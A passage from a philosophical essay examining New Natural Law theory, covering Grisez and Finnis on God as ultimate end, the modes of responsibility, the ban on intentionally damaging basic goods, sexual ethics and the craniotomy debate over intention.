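Thomists object that an account like this makes God one good among others. Daniel McInerny (2003), in *Hierarchy and Direction for Choice*, argues that God unifies the human good by giving every other good its place and direction. Without such an order, he thinks, happiness is no more than the sum of separate goods. He thinks calling these goods parts of a larger fulfilment doesn't solve the problem. Putting is part of golf, but nobody putts for the sake of golf, so he thinks this inclusive view cannot explain how people pursue lesser goods *for the sake of* the ultimate end.

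The golf example is less decisive than it looks, because a player may take great care over a putt for the sake of a good round, although the putt is part of the round. Grisez makes a similar point about families in harsh conditions, where helping another member stay healthy is part of the family's survival and can also be done for the sake of that survival.

Grisez can also repeat that the good of religion is harmony with God, not God himself. He says that people love persons for themselves, and love goods such as health for what they contribute to those persons' lives. In his account of the ultimate end, God is among the persons for whose sake people act.

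A Thomist could still object that Grisez makes God one member of a community. Grisez describes the joy that the blessed take in created goods as somehow within their joy in God, which suggests that God is more than the most important member. But he doesn't explain how, and the language of community fits awkwardly with his insistence in 2001 that God is not a person in the sense that we are. Daniel McInerny's position also has a drawback, since he says that the goods of family life are for the sake of philosophical truth, and many good parents would not recognise their lives in that description.

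### What an atheist can accept

Someone who defines natural law, as Aquinas does, as a rational creature's share in God's eternal law will say that an atheist cannot hold a natural law theory. But on this definition she still shares in natural law, even if she has never heard of the eternal law. Anyone who says she does not has to show that denying God damages her knowledge of the goods as well as her explanation of them. Tollefsen's remarks about false theories partly support this, but they concern how likely people are to go wrong about difficult cases, and they give no reason to think she is wrong that her own children's health is good.

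Someone who doesn't believe in God can't accept all of Grisez's version of the theory, because it includes a creator and an ultimate end that includes God's goodness. Finnis's 1980 book would be much easier for her to accept, since she could reject the last chapter's answer, though she may still find its question interesting. She could keep practical insight, the other basic goods and the ideal of integral human fulfilment, and count religion as a good only if God exists.

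According to Grisez, she would lose religion's power to give a whole life a single purpose. Yet in 2008 he says that people who, through no fault of their own, don't know of God can take as their ultimate end a life shaped by what they sincerely believe is good for persons and communities. Any choice they make could bear on that end. If they can organise their lives around it, religion is not the only good that can unify a life.

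In his formula for the ultimate end, Grisez says that we should include God and other intelligent creatures *insofar as we know them* and can cooperate with them. A woman who sees no reason to think that God exists could follow this as far as her knowledge goes, by intending the good of everyone she can help or harm. She and a believer could work together on that basis, like the two nurses on one ward. They would still disagree about whether their patients' lives come from God and whether their work will do any good beyond the patients' deaths. In Grisez's full version of the theory, the believer is right on both questions.

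## What the metaphysical dispute changes in moral norms

The two nurses on the ward agree that their patients' health is worth protecting, but they may still disagree about whether to lie to a frightened patient or move a friend up the waiting list. To get from the goods to norms about such cases, new natural lawyers start with a first principle of morality, specify it in eight "modes of responsibility", and apply these to kinds of action.

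### From the goods to an "ought"

The first principle of practical reason requires only that an action have some point, and wrong actions usually do. Grisez and colleagues imagine someone who finds a new novel on a library's reserve shelf, throws away the six-month waiting list and takes the book home. She expects a real benefit, but she also knows that people can't live in harmony if they treat others as they would not want to be treated, and she sets this aside because she is eager to read the book.

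On this account, the moral "ought" doesn't need a source of its own. Each practical principle directs people to some good. Grisez and colleagues write that in morality "truth is the whole, and falsity is a part", meaning that someone tempted by a feeling to act on one principle and ignore the rest ought to do what all of them together direct.

In *Christian Moral Principles*, the first principle of morality is that people ought to choose only options whose willing is "compatible with a will toward integral human fulfillment". Integral human fulfillment is the flourishing of all persons in all the basic goods. Nobody can bring it about, since it includes people who are dead or not yet born, so Grisez treats it as an ideal, like perfect love. The ideal works mainly as a test of a person's attitude. A man who spends his evenings on the cello and never learns Greek can pass, as long as he doesn't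 come to think learning is worthless.

The principle is too general to settle most cases, so Grisez lists eight ways in which feelings can narrow a person's openness to the goods. The modes of responsibility rule these out. In simplified form, the list in *Christian Moral Principles* is as follows.

1. Do not let laziness keep you from acting for a good.
2. Do not, out of enthusiasm or impatience, do alone what would be better done with others.
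3. Do not satisfy a craving unless this is part of pursuing some good.
4. Do not let fear or disgust put you off unless there is a real evil to avoid.
5. Do not favour some people over others because of your feelings, unless the goods themselves require it.
6. Do not prefer the experience of a good to the reality.
7. Do not damage a good out of hostility.
8. Do not damage one instance of a good because you want another instance more.

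The library user violates the fifth mode, and someone who plugs into the experience machine for life presumably violates the sixth.

Applying a mode to a kind of action gives a specific norm. Under the fifth mode, a reserved book should go to the next person on the list. This norm has exceptions, because the people waiting might agree that a student with an exam tomorrow should have the book first. The seventh and eighth modes produce norms without exceptions, because Grisez holds that no further detail can make it reasonable to choose to destroy an instance of a basic good. *Moral absolutes in the New Natural Law Theory* draws the same contrast.

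### The ban on destroying an instance of a good

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Murphy reconstructs Finnis's 1980 argument for the ban. Applied to the political leader who could end a just war by bombing civilians, the argument goes as follows.

1. If he kills the civilians for no further purpose, he treats their lives as worthless, which they are not.
2. If he kills them to save other people, his choice makes sense only if the lives he saves are worth more than the lives he destroys.
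3. No instance of a basic good is worth more than another, or less, or exactly the same.
4. So in either case his choice presupposes something false about the goods, and is wrong.

Murphy notes that the same reasoning excludes lying, as an intentional attack on knowledge.

Step 3 assumes incommensurability, which the drowning child case already gave us reason to doubt. Step 2 is open to doubt even if step 3 is true. Someone who spends the evening with her brother and misses choir practice needn't think her brother's company is worth more than the singing. So it isn't obvious why the leader must think the lives he saves are worth more.

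A defender can answer that she only passes over the singing, while the leader acts against the civilians' lives. Grisez's version of the argument, in *Christian Moral Principles*, depends on something like this distinction. He says that a person who destroys one instance of a good for the sake of another subordinates one part of human fulfilment to another without a reasonable basis, only because one desire is stronger. So the argument needs both incommensurability and a moral difference between not pursuing a good and attacking it.

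Porter objects that this difference looks decisive only to someone who already thinks that what matters is a person's stance towards the goods, not people's overall well-being. Grisez replies that the goods are aspects of persons, so refusing to attack them includes respect for persons and more. But the two standards can conflict. If a guide tells a panicking climber that the drop below him is much smaller than it is, she damages his knowledge and may save his life. Grisez thinks she does wrong, and anyone who judges by the climber's well-being will probably think she doesn't.

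The ban covers only intentional damage. Tollefsen explains that a ban on causing any damage would be impossible to live by, because every choice leaves some good unpursued and even a well-meant act can have harmful effects. Under the narrower ban, new natural lawyers condemn murder, suicide, euthanasia and intentional killing in war. How far the ban reaches therefore depends heavily on what counts as intending damage.

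### Whether the first principle of morality assumes too much

Murphy calls Grisez's approach a "master rule" approach because a single rule generates the others. He objects that Grisez justifies the rule by its purpose, which is to guide choices towards overall human fulfilment without excluding ways of living that might contribute to a complete human community. Murphy asks why we should assume in advance that a proper response to the goods must have such a community in view. Someone could know that health and friendship are good without knowing that.

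Murphy instead starts from what we know about the goods and rejects any choice that presupposes something false about them, as in the argument about the leader. Finnis reasoned this way in 1980, before he adopted Grisez's principle. Murphy thinks this method assumes less about morality but requires detailed knowledge of what the goods are like.

In their 1987 article, Grisez and colleagues reply that the first principle of morality only expresses what the practical principles direct when they all work together, which is why they had sometimes presented the modes of responsibility without stating the first principle. Since each practical principle concerns a good for anyone, together they direct people to the good of everyone. In *Christian Moral Principles*, Grisez accepts that he cannot prove a first principle, but he argues that his formulation at least makes sense of several familiar ideas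 of wrongdoing, for example that it injures the community and mutilates the wrongdoer.

The reply succeeds if each practical principle gives a person reason to act for anyone's good. If the man who asked why he should help a stranger learn Greek has no reason to do so, then the principles taken together do not direct him towards a community of all persons, and Murphy is right that Grisez has added it.

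But Murphy's method has a similar difficulty with fairness. The library user could say that she believes nothing false about the goods. She knows that the next reader would enjoy the novel as much as she will, but she prefers to be the one who reads it. On either approach, a list of goods does not seem enough to show what is wrong with this. Grisez's later principle, which directs people to intend a community that includes God, assumes even more.

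Neither approach mentions form or needs a theory of human nature to get from the goods to the norms. Such a theory can still affect the norms if it affects what a particular good consists in, which is the issue in sexual ethics, or what counts as acting against a good, which is the issue in the craniotomy case.

### Marriage and the purpose of the sexual faculties

Moschella says in Public Discourse that new natural lawyers and older natural lawyers such as Feser differ over sexual ethics mainly in their reasons. Both condemn sex outside the marriage of a man and a woman, and both condemn contraception.

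New natural lawyers base their sexual ethics on the good of marriage. On Finnis's account, as Moschella explains it, marriage unites two people in body as well as in mind, and having and raising children fulfils that union. Two bodies become one only in coitus, because only coitus coordinates them towards a single biological end, reproduction, whether or not a child results. A sexual act therefore realises the good of marriage only if it is of this type and the spouses do it to express a permanent and exclusive commitment. Finnis holds that every other sexual act is contrary to the good of marriage. George and Patrick Lee add that such acts treat the body as a tool for satisfying the conscious mind.

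The older argument, which its critics call the "perverted faculty argument", starts from the purpose of a bodily faculty. Casanova (2020), in *The underlying assumptions of Germain Grisez's critique of the perverted faculty argument*, defends the version he finds in Aquinas. On this account, nature joins pleasure to eating, rest and sex so that animals will do what they need to do, and human beings must use reason to keep the pleasure and its purpose together. The purpose of semen is to produce children whom the parents then bring up, so Aquinas thinks it wrong to emit semen deliberately in a way that rules out conception. He also condemns sex outside marriage, because a child born from it might not be brought up properly.

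Grisez objected that the same reasoning would forbid people to chew gum after the sugar has gone, or to wear earplugs. Casanova replies that Aquinas already dealt with such cases. A man who walks on his hands uses them for something other than their purpose, but this does little harm to the human good, whereas the survival of the species depends on sex. Casanova thinks both Grisez and Feser go wrong by looking for one rule that applies to every faculty.

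This is a reasonable answer to the examples of gum and earplugs, but it changes the argument. If misusing a faculty is seriously wrong only when an important human good is at stake, the seriousness of the wrong depends largely on that good rather than on the faculty's purpose. Casanova is then closer to Grisez, who condemns contraception as a choice to impede the good of life, than his criticism suggests.

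Facts about the body also matter to the new natural lawyers, although Moschella denies that such facts ground the norms. The claim that only coitus makes two bodies one is a claim about organisms. Two people could both see the point of a lifelong, exclusive union that welcomes children and still disagree about whether an infertile couple's intercourse has a biological end that a same-sex couple's lacks. Defenders say that the infertile couple's act is of the reproductive type, and critics ask why the type should matter when neither couple can conceive.

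Starting from the good of marriage rather than the purpose of the sexual faculties leads to a stricter verdict in at least one case. Moschella reports Finnis's view that a husband cannot realise the good of marriage even with his own wife if he would be willing to have an affair in some circumstances, or if he merely approves of other people's non-marital sex. On this view, he does wrong by sleeping with her until he changes his mind. The faculty argument gives no obvious reason to think so, since his organs serve their purpose whatever he approves of.

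Many people reject both arguments. Murphy's encyclopedia entry cites Stephen Macedo (1995) as a critic who argues against the marital good. Someone could also accept that marriage is a basic good but deny that other sexual acts damage it, just as eating dinner alone does not damage the good of friendship. New natural lawyers reply that sex outside marriage offers only the illusion of union. Two men who have looked after each other for thirty years are unlikely to find that convincing. They disagree with new natural lawyers about what sex and marriage are, and they could accept that human nature grounds the good of friendship without changing their view. For the most part, then, the metaphysical dispute changes how verdicts in sexual ethics are justified without changing the verdicts.

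Contraception also raises the problem of intention. Grisez allows a couple to avoid conception by abstaining, because he thinks they are only refraining from causing a state of affairs that would include bad consequences as well as a child. Porter replies that a couple using contraceptives could describe their intention in the same way.

### Craniotomy

Before caesarean sections became safe, doctors sometimes attended labours in which the child's head could not pass through the mother's pelvis. If the doctor did nothing, both mother and child would probably die. The doctor could save the mother by crushing the child's skull and removing the body, an operation called craniotomy.

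Finnis, Grisez and Boyle argue that the doctor need not intend the child's death. Tollefsen explains their account by saying that a person who acts adopts a proposal, made up of an end and the means to it, and intends only what the proposal includes. Everything else is a side effect, however certain or immediate it is. The doctor proposes to change the dimensions of the skull so that he can remove the child. The death does not help him do this, and the plan would work just as well if the child survived. So the absolute ban does not apply, and the doctor has to ask whether it is fair to accept the death as a side effect. Grisez thought that in this case it was.

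In 1973 Finnis complained that Grisez's way of identifying intentions was too far from common sense, since it would let a man committing suicide say that he was choosing only a long period of peace and quiet and would gladly be revived afterwards. Finnis later gave up the criticism, but O'Brien and Koons, in *Objects of Intention*, think it was correct.

O'Brien and Koons apply the Aristotelian distinction between form and matter to actions. A person's plan gives an action its form. Its matter is the exercise of some power, such as walking or a surgeon's skill, and that power already tends towards certain results. We choose among such exercises much as we choose among words, whose meanings we cannot change by deciding to mean something else. O'Brien and Koons conclude that a person who exercises a power intends any result that a normal practitioner knows to be part of exercising it, even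 if the plan makes no use of that result. Every doctor knows that crushing a child's skull kills the child, so on their view a doctor who does this intends the death.

They do not use "normal" to mean "usual". In 1848 the railway worker Phineas Gage survived when an iron rod shot through his skull, but someone who fired a rod through another person's head as a stunt would still intend to kill. Conversely, if an enemy put a school beside every military base, every air strike on a base would kill children, but their deaths would not be part of what it is to bomb a base.

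O'Brien and Koons also accuse the new natural lawyers of inconsistency. George and Patrick Lee insist that a person is a living body, not a mind that uses one. Yet if the doctor's plan alone determines what he intends, the movements of his hands seem to be raw material that his mind gives meaning to. O'Brien and Koons call this account of action "implicitly Cartesian".

A defender can reply that the doctor's plan is a plan for a living body to carry out, but that having a body does not make every normal result of an action part of its aim. An oncologist may prescribe a drug that she knows will make her patient's hair fall out. Hair loss is a normal result of the treatment, so O'Brien and Koons seem to imply that she intends it, which few people would say. They could accept this and add that she may harm a part of the body for the sake of the whole, but they would then be allowing some intentional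 harm, as they already do in punishment. Because they count more results as intended, they need exceptions to the ban on intentional harm that new natural lawyers avoid.

The account in terms of plans has a serious weakness, which even someone who doesn't believe in form and matter can see. Porter points out that every action has many true descriptions, and she finds no way in Grisez's theory to select the right one. Grisez says that a woman who can stop a rapist only by cutting his throat merely accepts his death, whereas a doctor who kills a patient to end unbearable pain intends it. But if the lethal drug relieved the pain without killing, the doctor would stop too. Porter suspects that Grisez decides beforehand which killings are wrong and then describes the intentions to match.

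Grisez's defenders can say that the doctor ends the pain through the patient's death, while the woman needs only to stop her attacker. That is plausible, but the doctor could answer that he aims only at permanent unconsciousness, which is much like the excuse that worried Finnis in 1973. The collaborators have disagreed about such cases. O'Brien and Koons report that Finnis thinks a state can execute a criminal without intending to kill him, and that Grisez and Boyle do not see how this is possible.

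A version of Porter's suspicion also applies to O'Brien and Koons. An embryo that implants in a fallopian tube cannot survive, and the tube may rupture and kill the mother. O'Brien and Koons would let a surgeon remove the tube because, they argue, the embryo's position there is unnatural and only delays its death. But they count removing an embryo from a healthy womb as intentional killing. Though the distinction is intelligible, it depends on judgments about which circumstances are natural, and someone who doubted their conclusions could doubt those judgments too.

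The two accounts lead to different judgments about real cases. In 2010 the public learned that a Catholic hospital in Phoenix, Arizona, had ended a pregnancy because the mother's pulmonary hypertension put her life at severe risk. The hospital's moral analysis drew on Grisez, who had written in 1970 that his account could justify removing a fetus when the pregnancy was dangerously overloading an ill mother's heart. O'Brien and Koons conclude that the doctors intentionally killed the child and that nothing could justify doing so.

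When the mother's life is not in danger, the two sides reach the same verdict again. O'Brien and Koons imagine an academic whose pregnancy makes her too sick to work, and who has a surgeon perform a craniotomy so that she can finish a book. They argue that new natural lawyers cannot say she intends the child's death, and that if life and knowledge have no common measure, it is hard to say that the loss is too great. New natural lawyers can still condemn her for unfairness, since she would not want anyone to end her life for the sake of a book. But that objection would rest on the fifth mode, not on the absolute ban on killing.

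Critics of both sides may think the doctor's intention matters much less. Many people would let him perform the craniotomy because the child will die whatever he does. Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose 1971 defence of abortion O'Brien and Koons discuss, argues that a woman may have a fetus removed from her body even though it will die. Boyle agreed with her that such a killing can be indirect, but thought the harm was out of proportion to the benefit.

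The life-saving cases are therefore where metaphysics changes the verdict, and the relevant metaphysics is an account of actions. A new natural lawyer could accept that flourishing is the perfection of the human form and still think that the doctor does not intend the child's death. He would change his mind only if he also accepted that the power a person exercises limits what they can leave out of their plan.
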